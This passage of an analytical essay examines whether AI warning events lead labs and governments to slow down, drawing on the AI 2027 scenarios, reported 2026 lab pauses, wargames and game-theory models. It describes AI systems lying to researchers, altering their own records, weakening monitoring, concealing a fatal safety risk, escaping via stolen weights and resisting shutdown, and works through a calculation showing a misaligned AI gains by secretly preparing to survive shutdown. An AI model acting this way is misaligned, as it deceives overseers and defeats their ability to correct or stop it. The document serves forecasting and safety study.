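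A government that wanted to act in December 2026 would have more options than in July. The Republicans suffered losses in November's elections, and Lotz expects power in Washington to shift soon. If Kingdon is right, another incident in 2027 would be more likely to produce a law than the attack on Hugging Face was, because detailed proposals now exist and the attack has already made people worry.

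### The case that warnings produce restraint

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in three months when the evidence was clear. It says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know what standards its rivals were keeping. When the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories in March 2023 to pause their largest training runs for six months, no leading company announced that it would. The request had more than a thousand prominent signatures at the start, but no incident like those of 2026 had occurred.

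The second pause is particularly good evidence because it suggests that OpenAI learned something from the first. Before the first pause, staff had seen agents misbehaving for weeks, but wider action came only after the agents attacked another company. In September, OpenAI halted its most capable models after a much smaller breach.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for its restraint either. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they probably didn't see it as a disaster.

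OpenAI and Anthropic paused with much of the race still ahead, as some players of Intelligence Rising did earlier in the game. No player delayed the final deployment, when they were about to win, and the companies' pauses don't show whether they would act differently at that point.

### The case that the restraint was brief, partial and reversible

OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 14 and 11 days. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the leading AI company shuts down its best model and spends months with a much less useful one. No company did anything comparable in 2026.

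The longest delays applied to releases, but a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it in its own research. In AI 2027 the danger comes from internal use, so postponing Agent-4's public release would not have prevented the takeover.

Even the six-week delay of Anthropic's pretraining may have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In the same model, the 14-day waiting rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic followed it throughout a takeoff.

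The work is also speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks of the year would still make about as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches observes that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see when training begins. A LessWrong commenter wonders whether the company had only finished one stage of its usual cycle and would spend the time on the next. There is some evidence against this. In an October document for investors, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic said it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Another commenter thinks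 an employee would expose a fake pause. But Anthropic still decides what the pause involves and when it ends.

Better access for outsiders could make such promises more credible. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving embedded evaluators access like that of employees. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

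The two readings are compatible because they describe different kinds of halt. The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence that a company will halt a particular activity for days or weeks when its model has visibly escaped, engineers can fix the cause, and the company can decide for itself when to resume. They give much less reason to expect a halt of several months over evidence as ambiguous as the memo in AI 2027. In that case, the company would have to give up most of its lead without knowing whether the danger was real or when it would end.

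Published forecasts don't settle whether those in charge would slow down after an incident. The AI Futures Project gives a 5–20% chance to Plan A or something like it, but that estimate is for an international deal, whether or not an incident comes first. A more useful forecast would specify the kind of incident, how long the pause must last and whether it must cover internal use. Given what happened in 2026, a forecaster should give a high probability to some pause after a public escape and a far lower one to a three-month pause in all frontier training.

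Anthropic's delay will be another test in January. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. He still calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first.

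## Will a decision to slow down change the outcome?

A company that stops work for a few months gains time, and the time is useful only if people can do something with it. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee's vote leads to a good future because five more things go right afterwards:

- Agent-4 doesn't resist when OpenBrain restricts it and then shuts it down.
- A less capable model, whose reasoning people can read, is still good enough to do the research.
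- The government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power.
- Researchers find out how to align a very capable AI within months.
- The committee doesn't use its control of that AI to seize power.

Nobody has carried out a slowdown like this, so the evidence consists mainly of arguments, a second scenario from the same organisation and a few games.

### Would Agent-4 let OpenBrain shut it down?

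When the committee votes, OpenBrain is running about half a million copies of Agent-4. OpenBrain locks their shared memory, and Agent-4 reacts by keeping mostly to its assigned tasks. It lies when researchers question it, but it does not try to escape or influence the committee. OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, the model that replaces it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that AI research is by then moving too fast for unassisted humans to keep up, and that the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

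A reader commenting on the original post objected that Agent-4 is implausibly passive. If the committee may well vote to slow down, waiting is dangerous for Agent-4 too. It could prepare a way to keep running elsewhere, let a competitor get a copy of it, or try to influence the people who will decide. The reader thought some of these options carried little risk and that the story should explain why Agent-4 took none of them. The reader also asked how OpenBrain could plan and test the memory lock in secret if Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity.

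The objection is strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Agent-4 has a 50% chance of surviving the vote if it does nothing. Secret preparations would give it a 30% chance of surviving a shutdown, but might also raise the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 55% by arousing suspicion. If it prepared, its chance of survival would be about 62% (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3) rather than 50%, so it should prepare. Waiting is better only if preparations are very likely to expose it or very unlikely to work.

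Kokotajlo called this the best objection the team had received so far, but replied that he had already thought of it and decided not to change the story. He wrote that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the result it wants. The committee might also decide on the memory lock out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could respond. An escape while people were still collecting evidence would be extremely risky. But if Agent-4 could persuade people to keep it running, he wrote, the race ending already shows what would happen, so the objection may be an argument that the slowdown ending is implausible.

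He suggested ways the slowdown could work but conceded that an AI with broader skills might prevent it. He added that no one playing the AI in the team's wargames had tried the reader's strategies, possibly because the players lacked imagination. Since people played the AI, the games are only weak evidence that a real AI would be passive.

The real agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 did so during ordinary coding work, when they faced no threat of shutdown. Their behavior is a reason to doubt that a more capable model would leave its restraints alone, but it doesn't show how that model would react to the threat of being switched off. The objection also matters less if people slow down earlier. A model that is no better at hacking than the staff who guard it has fewer ways to resist, so a vote to slow down in June 2027 would depend less on the model's cooperation than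 a vote that October.

### A version in which Agent-4 resists

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, changes two of AI 2027's main assumptions. In it, Agent-4 acts to protect itself, and OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind.

In this version, the warning event comes earlier, in the spring of 2027. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. According to its records, the model had identified the risk of an overdose but didn't report it to the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Congress provides $1.5 billion for research on interpreting and controlling AI. Elaris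 then uses NeuroMorph's interpretability research to train a model called Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

In September, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its aims. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the copy allies with DeepCent's misaligned model. After the memo leaks, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Human experts find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own records, but they judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

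OpenBrain obeys, but copies of Agent-4 survive elsewhere. Agent-4 makes its weights public and offers to help governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. By December it influences weapons in several of them, an Iranian drone attack has hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China are threatening nuclear war. Elara-3 advises the White House to make a deal. The three AIs divide the resources of space. DeepCent's model gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

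| | Slowdown ending | *Compete for Control* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 after the shutdown order | Stops running | Runs in more than a dozen countries |
| Where the aligned AI comes from | OpenBrain builds it in about three months | A rival company already has one |
| Who gets the merged computing power | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
| AI development in 2028 | Continues at great speed | Stops for most of the year, then resumes under a speed limit |
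| Share of space for people | Most of it | A quarter |

Humanity survives in both versions, so a slowdown is still useful when the AI resists, but it is much more disruptive. To enforce the treaty, governments initially have to switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, which throws the economy into disarray.

The Americans also give up a lot of space, considering that the AIs put their own chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. If the Americans agreed with that estimate, they should accept the deal only if a quarter of space is worth at least 90% as much to them as all of it, leaving aside the deaths a war would cause. That may be true of people who care mostly about Earth. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 is cautious, like the people it represents, and wants to avoid the destruction of a war.

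Agent-4's resistance accounts for only part of the difference between the two stories. The AI Futures Project also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. The government is particularly lucky to have Elara-3, an aligned model it can consult. If Agent-4 had escaped from the single dominant company of AI 2027, the government would have had no such model and would have had to build one while Agent-4 was at large.

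The main author also acknowledges that the treaty could easily have broken down, leading to an attempted takeover and a world war. He wrote the version in which it holds partly because that was easier to model. He was surprised that his ending was so close to the slowdown ending, but he had borrowed the idea of a jointly designed successor from it after two other endings ran into problems. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that a slowdown tends to end in such a bargain.

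### Can a less capable model do the work?

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up capability to make its AI easier to supervise. The resulting model, Safer-1, starts from the same basic training as the older Agent-2 and lacks the wordless internal memory that made later models hard to follow. Its developers rephrase its written reasoning so it cannot easily hide messages in the wording. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

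Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. Whether that is enough depends on what OpenBrain needs it for. For safety work, a trustworthy researcher working at 20 times human speed is more useful than a faster one that may be falsifying the results. But DeepCent has not slowed down in the same way, and it catches up within about two months.

OpenBrain recovers because the handicap soon disappears. By January, Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and people can still read its reasoning. This assumes that researchers can regain most of the capability lost by keeping the reasoning readable in the time it takes a rival to draw level, which is a stronger assumption than the figure of 20 suggests.

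The AI Futures Project's later scenario assumes the opposite. Elaris at first insists on readable reasoning, and falls further behind OpenBrain even though it has more computing power. It then switches to a more efficient kind of reasoning that is not readable, and relies on interpretability to keep the model honest. The same organisation has therefore published one scenario in which a model with readable reasoning catches up and another in which it can't. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which fits the second scenario better, but one example isn't enough to show that readable reasoning must put a developer at a disadvantage.

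Even in the slowdown ending, people can read the leading model's reasoning only for a short time. By February, OpenBrain has Safer-3, which returns to a more advanced design similar to Agent-4's. Humans can no longer follow its reasoning directly and depend on Safer-2 to do so. OpenBrain therefore has about three months to solve the problem with readable models.

### Taking over the rivals' computers

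OpenBrain can take this detour only because it gets its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. America has about 70%, but the part OpenBrain doesn't get is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the merger is legally and politically possible only because the competitors' leaders cooperate. The leaders bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computers, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under new management. This all takes about a month.

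Such cooperation seems unlikely in late 2026. Players of Intelligence Rising almost never used the Defense Production Act, the law the President relies on. Anthropic, one of the real leaders, now has public shareholders, who might sue even if its chief executive agreed to hand over its data centres for a token sum. A government that believed a takeover was weeks away could use far more pressure, but OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 would have to convince its competitors as well as the President. Those competitors might reasonably ask why the company that built the dangerous model should receive everyone's computers. In *Compete for Control*, the President merges OpenBrain into Elaris instead, because tests suggest that Elaris has the more trustworthy model.

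OpenBrain's extra computing power also gives it only a modest advantage in research speed. In February 2028 it has five times as much as DeepCent, but its AI makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. By then American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%, so the lead depends on sabotage as well as on the merger.

To China, a merger of this kind looks like preparation for victory. The Chinese government fears America will soon be impossible to catch, asks for a joint slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. It has been preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but neither side trusts the other's promises and they agree on nothing. In Intelligence Rising, the second-place team sometimes attacked in this situation. If China attacked in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain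 might lose the months it had gained for safety research.

### Solving alignment by January

OpenBrain's method, which Kokotajlo and colleagues set out in an appendix, has five steps:

1. Train Safer-1, which is misaligned but easy to supervise.
2. Try many ways of training it, and read its reasoning to see which of the intended goals it has really adopted.
3. Use the best method to train Safer-2, which is aligned and readable.
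4. Have Safer-2 oversee the training of Safer-3, which is much smarter and which humans can't read.
5. Repeat the fourth step with ever more capable models.

The techniques for the new training include making it hard for a model to tell when it is in training, having AIs debate each other to expose false claims, and spending perhaps 40% of the training budget on alignment instead of 1%. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the programming. According to the appendix's estimate, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this work without AIs.

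About two months pass between Safer-1 and Safer-2. If Safer-1 speeds up alignment research 20-fold, as it does other AI research, those two months equal 40 months of unaided work, or a little over three years. Nobody knows whether three years would be enough. The speedup might be smaller for alignment, because it is easier to see whether a model has become more capable than whether its goals have improved. The table gives the time OpenBrain would need under different assumptions.

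| Unaided work needed | Time at 20 times human speed | Time at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 10 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| 30 years | 18 months | 6 years |

These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because OpenBrain's models would improve during the work. But DeepCent is level with OpenBrain by December, so only the shortest time in the table fits comfortably within the scenario's timeline.

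The second step could also fail because researchers keep trying new training methods until a model's reasoning looks right, and they could stop at a model with bad goals and harmless-looking thoughts. Suppose that 5% of the methods they try produce an aligned model, that all aligned models pass inspection, and that inspectors catch 95% of the misaligned ones. For every 1,000 methods, about 50 aligned models and 48 misaligned ones would pass, so the first model to pass would have only about a 51% chance of being aligned. If inspectors caught 99% of the misaligned models, that chance would rise to 84%, and if they caught 80%, it would fall to 21%.

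Better inspection improves these odds, and so does finding methods that work more often. Trying more methods makes it more likely that something will pass, but does not improve the odds. OpenBrain's researchers try to protect the inspection by never training a model to make its thoughts look nice, but choosing among many models by their thoughts also favors those whose thoughts look nice, though less strongly than training would.

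Any mistake in one model carries over to later ones. AIs write most of the tests for Safer-4 and most of the argument that it is safe, and the human researchers know that they will have no way to detect an error afterwards. OpenBrain continues anyway because DeepCent is close behind. By then OpenBrain, which decided in October to slow down, has decided to hurry again, with better evidence of safety than before but a far more powerful system.

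One critic of AI 2027 expects more gradual progress, with several companies releasing models often and each model differing only slightly from the last. Developers who did their job properly could then make each model somewhat better aligned than its predecessor. If so, researchers would not have to solve alignment all at once after a crisis, though slowing down would still give them more time at each stage.

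### Who controls the AI afterwards?

If OpenBrain succeeds, a small group of people controls an AI that obeys them. After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. The merger that provided the computing power also removed the independent companies that might have opposed them.

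In the story, the full committee must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behaviour. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can see all the others' conversations with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask those models for help with a plot. Readable reasoning also makes it harder to build an AI that is secretly loyal to one person. These safeguards protect the members from one another more than they protect everyone else, since the whole committee could agree to keep its power.

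The committee begins to abuse that power before the happy ending. In May 2028 the public receives a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair by giving both major parties the same AI help, partly out of principle and partly because a member might otherwise expose it. But when voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President avoids the details.

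Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss at length the danger that committee members will seize power. Members who favour democracy could alert Congress or the press, and a divided committee could not turn the AIs on its opponents. Power might then pass to Congress and eventually back to the public. But ambitious members could remove the rest, and some might refuse to give up power for fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes. An aligned AI could also give them an exceptionally safe and bloodless way to take over. Once in control, they could probably keep power indefinitely.

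The paper suggests possible remedies for this concern but doesn't claim that people would adopt them. Developers could train AIs to follow the law, to refuse to help with coups and to stay out of disputes over who legitimately governs. They could also give many groups access to the same powerful abilities and have many people monitor the most dangerous uses. Someone would have to put these measures in place before the AI took over most government work, and the slowdown leaves little time for that too.

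### "Wildly optimistic miracles"

Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's review of AI 2027, thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the authors didn't intend it to be realistic but suspects it's even less realistic than they believe. He doesn't object to an "exercise in hope", and has written one himself, but he wants readers to know when they are reading one.

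The authors had largely given that warning in their appendices. They also say there that they wrote partly to draw criticism from more optimistic people, and they invite AI companies to publish their own account of how things could go well. Harms's complaint about labelling is still fair, because a reader who sees only the two endings side by side could miss the difference between them.

The difficulties above do not establish his stronger claim that the race ending is the only realistic path. Agent-4's passivity and the speed of the alignment research are the weakest parts of the story, and they are hard to defend together, because an AI that can do years of research in weeks could probably also resist. The merger is easier to imagine, since governments can put great pressure on companies in an emergency. Even if one step fails, extinction does not have to follow. *Compete for Control*,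 for example, drops the assumption of passivity and ends in a damaging compromise.

Several of the difficulties also come from the kind of slowdown OpenBrain attempts. It acts alone, for a few months, with a rival close behind, so its readable model has to become competitive quickly and its researchers have to succeed on the first attempt. If the US and China stopped together, neither would be necessary. A joint pause would need checks that both governments trust, and the authors describe several, including inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off and tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. The authors expect politics to be a greater obstacle than technology.

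### What happened when people played it out

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, and players' published accounts give some idea of how a joint pause might come about. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI itself, a part that began with a roll of dice. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which his character became more capable, including at training still more powerful AIs.

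Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably have thought of better plans than he did when playing the AI. A game in which a person plays the AI may therefore be too easy for humans to win, especially in the later rounds. This limitation may also explain why the strategies that worried the commenter never came up in the team's wargames.

Another participant, writing on LessWrong, compared two of these games. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The agreement resembles the plan for a joint slowdown that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

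The AIs easily won the second game, in which the determined government was China's. It regarded both human extinction and American control of AI as unacceptable. The American government, the companies and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected they would in reality.

The participant attributes the difference to what each country could do without a deal. The United States could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to agree to almost any pause that gave it a share of the future. China had no such alternative to threaten America with, and even if it put all its resources into safety and closing the gap in computing power, it would have nothing to offer an American leader who didn't fear a takeover. Even a friendly country such as Brazil would not support a Chinese counterproposal, because it feared opposing the United States.

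If this is right, the effect of a warning event depends on which country it convinces. Evidence that alarmed only the country in second place might change very little, because that country cannot stop the leader. If the same evidence alarmed Washington, it could lead to a pause that Beijing would welcome.

The second game also went wrong before anyone had to choose. The player who plays the AI draws its goals at random from a range that includes good, bad and mixed ones. This time the AI wanted a great deal of power but had some ethical limits. In their safety tests, the companies looked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would not have engaged in anyway, so they found nothing. The AI gained influence by persuading people, well before it was superhuman at persuasion. Every important person needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their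 own aims.

The participant suggests that persuasion can make a fairly obedient AI dangerous, because people under its influence may rewrite its rules to suit it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about foreign policy. If Safer-3 were misaligned, the committee's control over its rules would therefore be little protection. However, the participant doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games.

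At one point missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important than before because most new AI chips come from there. Suppose the world's stock of chips equals two years of Taiwan's production. One month's output then adds about 4% to the stock. If strikes destroy three quarters of the chips, the same output adds about 17%, so whoever controls Taiwan can soon have a large share of the world's chips.

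Each of these results comes from a single game, and the explanations of why the games ended as they did come from one person. The determined American government won under rules that allowed a pause to succeed, and the account gives no details of how players checked that everyone complied. In Intelligence Rising, teams that signed such agreements often cheated. The Chinese player also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and said he would like to play again to see whether China could win.

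## How takeoff speed and the number of rivals change the odds

The Chinese player in the game that the AIs won might have secured a pause with three years instead of nine months, or with no rival. Takeoff speed and the number of rivals affect every step between a warning event and a better outcome, so a forecaster has to account for both when estimating each step.

### Multiplying the four steps

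The chance that a warning event averts a disaster is the product of the probabilities of the four steps: timely evidence, agreement, a slowdown and a changed outcome. If each were 0.7, the chance would be 0.24.

Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which makes a large difference to the overall odds. For example, a forecaster might consider two worlds equally likely. One has a slow takeoff and a single developer, and each of four steps has a 90% chance of success. The other has a fast takeoff and many rivals, and each step has a 30% chance. If the forecaster averages the two worlds at every step, each step gets 60% and the whole chain gets 13%. But the whole chain has a 66% chance of success in the slow world and a 1% chance in the fast one, which averages to 33%.

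The forecaster wrongly treats the steps as unrelated. If evidence arrives in time, takeoff is more likely to be slow, which improves the odds of the later steps. The correct probabilities for the four steps are 0.60, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88.

In the real world too, takeoff speed and the number of rivals link the steps, because each affects several of them at once. In a fast takeoff, people have less time to notice and investigate a problem, each week of a pause gives up more progress, and safety researchers have less time to use what they learn. More rivals mean more systems that might misbehave visibly, but also more possible culprits to investigate, more parties that have to agree to a pause, and more chances that one of them continues development anyway.

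### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how speed and rivalry interact. All its numbers are invented. Warning events arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per month for each developer. The response window lasts *W* months, and people need *d* months to react. An event in the last *d* months of the window comes too late, so only the first *W* − *d* months count. The chance of at least one usable warning is

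1 − exp(−*r*(*W* − *d*)),

where exp(−*r*(*W* − *d*)) is the chance that no event happens in time. If people need longer to react than the window lasts, the chance is zero.

Let *r* be 0.2, or one event every five months on average, and let *d* be two months, roughly the time OpenAI took after its first sign of trouble to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The chance of a usable warning is then 0.86 with a 12-month window and 0.18 with a three-month window. The second window is a quarter as long as the first, but its usable part is only a tenth as long, one month instead of ten, because people need two months to react in both cases.

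If there are *n* developers, events arrive *n* times as often, but all *n* developers must agree to slow down. Each agrees with probability 0.6, independently of the others, so the chance of a slowdown is

(1 − exp(−*nr*(*W* − *d*))) × 0.6ⁿ.

The 0.6 covers both accepting the evidence and acting on it. The model does not include whether slowing down works, so its results are the chances of a slowdown, not of a good ending.

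| Developers | Chance that all agree | Usable warning, 12-month window | Slowdown, 12-month window | Usable warning, 3-month window | Slowdown, 3-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Two | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Three | 0.22 | over 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Rivals reduce the chance of a slowdown much more when the window is long. In 12 months, a single developer will probably produce a usable warning, so two more developers add little evidence, and needing their agreement cuts the chance of a slowdown by more than half. In three months, the extra developers make a usable warning two and a half times as likely, which almost makes up for the difficulty of reaching agreement. Even so, the chance of a slowdown in the three-month window is only about one in ten, whether there is one developer or three.

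### What the result depends on

Three assumptions produce this pattern: developers decide independently, all of them must agree, and each produces as many events as a lone developer would. The next table shows the results for three developers when one assumption is changed at a time. For comparison, the chance of a slowdown with one developer is 0.52 for the long window and 0.11 for the short one.

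| Three developers | 12-month window | 3-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| They all make the same decision, with a 0.6 chance of slowing | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Agreement by any two is enough | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| They produce only as many events in total as one developer | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In the second and third rows, a slowdown is more likely with three developers than with one, because three produce more warnings and agreement is no harder to reach. Developers might all make the same decision if a single government decided for them or if each would stop only when the others did. Agreement by two might be enough if the third were years behind. In the last row, rivals add no evidence, so they reduce the chance of a slowdown by the same proportion in both windows.

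The model also assumes that events arrive at a fixed rate per month. If an AI misbehaves about once per stage of its development, a takeoff four times as fast would produce the same number of events in a quarter of the time. The rate would then be 0.8 a month in the three-month window, and one developer would have a 0.55 chance of producing a usable warning instead of 0.18. If people could also react four times as fast, in two weeks instead of two months, the chance would return to 0.86 and takeoff speed would make no difference. How much a fast takeoff lowers the chance of a usable warning therefore depends on which processes speed up with the AI.

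Some institutions would stay very slow. If AI advanced at Agent-4's pace, making about a year of algorithmic progress each week, a 12-week reporting delay like the one after the Medicare intrusion would span about 12 years of progress.

### When the warning changes the race

The model so far keeps the window and the number of developers the same after a warning. In practice a warning can change both.

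A pause can lengthen the window. Investigating a problem may take two months, but a prepared company might stop the dangerous work within two weeks and investigate afterwards. In the three-month window, a single developer would then have a 0.39 chance of receiving a warning early enough to act on, compared with 0.18 without the pause. This works only if the pause lasts until the investigation ends. It also fails if a rival is about to build an equally dangerous system, because the world then gains no time from one company's pause.

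A merger after a warning can make a slowdown more likely, because fewer developers then have to agree to it. Under the original assumptions, three developers with a three-month window have a 0.45 chance of a usable warning and a 0.10 chance of slowing down. If the warning leads a government to merge them immediately, only one decision-maker has to agree, with a 0.6 chance of doing so, and the chance of a slowdown rises to 0.27 (0.45 × 0.6). With one developer from the start, it would be 0.11, because one developer is less likely than three to produce a usable warning. A scenario that fixes the number of developers in advance leaves out the merger's effect.

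The merger in AI 2027's slowdown ending has a similar effect on the American side. The calculation assumes that the merged project is no keener to continue than any of its parts, but a government that merged companies to beat a rival might be keener. In AI 2027, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 because its leader fears losing the race. DeepCent is about six months behind at that point, and it is over a year before anyone finds evidence against Agent-4. The number of independent Chinese developers falls, but the race becomes more intense.

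A warning could also make each developer less willing to stop. If the probability that each agrees to stop fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the chance of a slowdown with three developers and a three-month window would fall from 0.10 to 0.03. A forecaster who considered this exactly as likely as a merger should raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.15, the average of 0.03 and the 0.27 expected after a merger. The estimate rises because a merger would increase the chance of a slowdown by more than lower willingness would reduce it.

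Greater secrecy would also make the first step less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. It also warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If developers hid half of all warning events, the chance of a usable warning in the example would drop from 0.45 to 0.26, with no change in how often the systems misbehaved.

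### Why a larger disaster might not deter anyone

Economists have modelled how developers respond to one another, and they disagree about whether evidence of greater danger slows a race. The most pessimistic result comes from David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which compares what a player gains by deploying AGI first with what it gains if its rival does. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of a disaster to each player. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

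- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Both players suffer the same expected loss from a disaster, so the loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large the disaster loss *D* is. With invented values of *V* = 100, *π* = 0.7, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the leader expects to lose 240 and the follower 300, so leading is better by 60. If a warning event convinces both players that *D* is 10,000, each payoff becomes far worse but the difference is still 60.

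The warning speeds up the race if each player thinks itself safer than its rival, because the worse a player expects a disaster to be, the more it gains by leading. If a player puts its own chance of building a safe system at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.6, leading is better by 160 when a disaster means a loss of 1,000 and by 1,060 when it means a loss of 10,000.

Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it leads to new rules about who pays for failures and who shares the gains. If the follower got half the prize in the first example, it would lose 265 and the leader 275, so each player would prefer to let the other go first. A penalty that only the leader pays would also stop the costs from cancelling out. Tan calculates that the penalty should be twice the disaster's cost to each player to make the leader wait as long as society would want. He concedes that nobody could put up that much money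 against the end of the world, although smaller penalties would still help.

Adding players doesn't change the result, because the shared loss cancels in every comparison between two players. Better verification has mixed effects in Tan's account. A developer that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful, but a lagging developer that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Players of Intelligence Rising behaved similarly when they attacked the leader near the end.

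The argument's weak point is its assumption that one player always deploys and that the danger is the same whichever player it is, which means waiting cannot prevent a disaster. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the size of the disaster would matter again.

### When stopping is contagious

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms developing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. Either firm can stop for good, and once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will stop too.

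In this version, greater danger does shorten the race. With one set of the paper's example values, the firms go no further than about 3.5 units of development. Doubling the initial risk lowers this limit to about 1.7. A warning event that doubled both firms' estimate of the risk should have the same effect, if each still expected the other to respond.

The result fails if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and creating danger. If the delay is long enough, the firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. A warning event that made companies more secretive or less trusting could therefore cause an endless race that a calmer industry would have avoided.

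A footnote extends the result for perfectly visible stopping to any number of firms. Each firm that stops leaves fewer still racing, until the last has nobody to race against. This contradicts the simple model, which assumes that developers decide independently and so multiplies the chance of agreement by 0.6 for each extra one. If all firms can see what the others are doing, more rivals need not make a slowdown harder. But with many firms, it is more likely that at least one is hiding something.

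*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause, restart and choose how fast to go. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. While it is above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. The results also depend on *α*, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β*, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

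If the risk per unit of time is constant once firms go beyond the safe level, it determines what they do:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because racing pays better;
- between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to a safe pace can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace can last and permanent racing cannot.

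With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then give up less speed by waiting for safety research, so a much smaller risk is enough to make them careful.

This model doesn't include a warning event, because firms know the risk from the start. But its boundaries suggest that the same event could affect firms very differently depending on their earlier estimate of the risk. With boundaries at 0.5 and 1, firms that raised their estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 would still race. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would make a safe pace possible but not guaranteed, since each firm would still race if it expected its rivals to. In this middle range, a public warning might help by persuading each firm that its rivals have become more careful.

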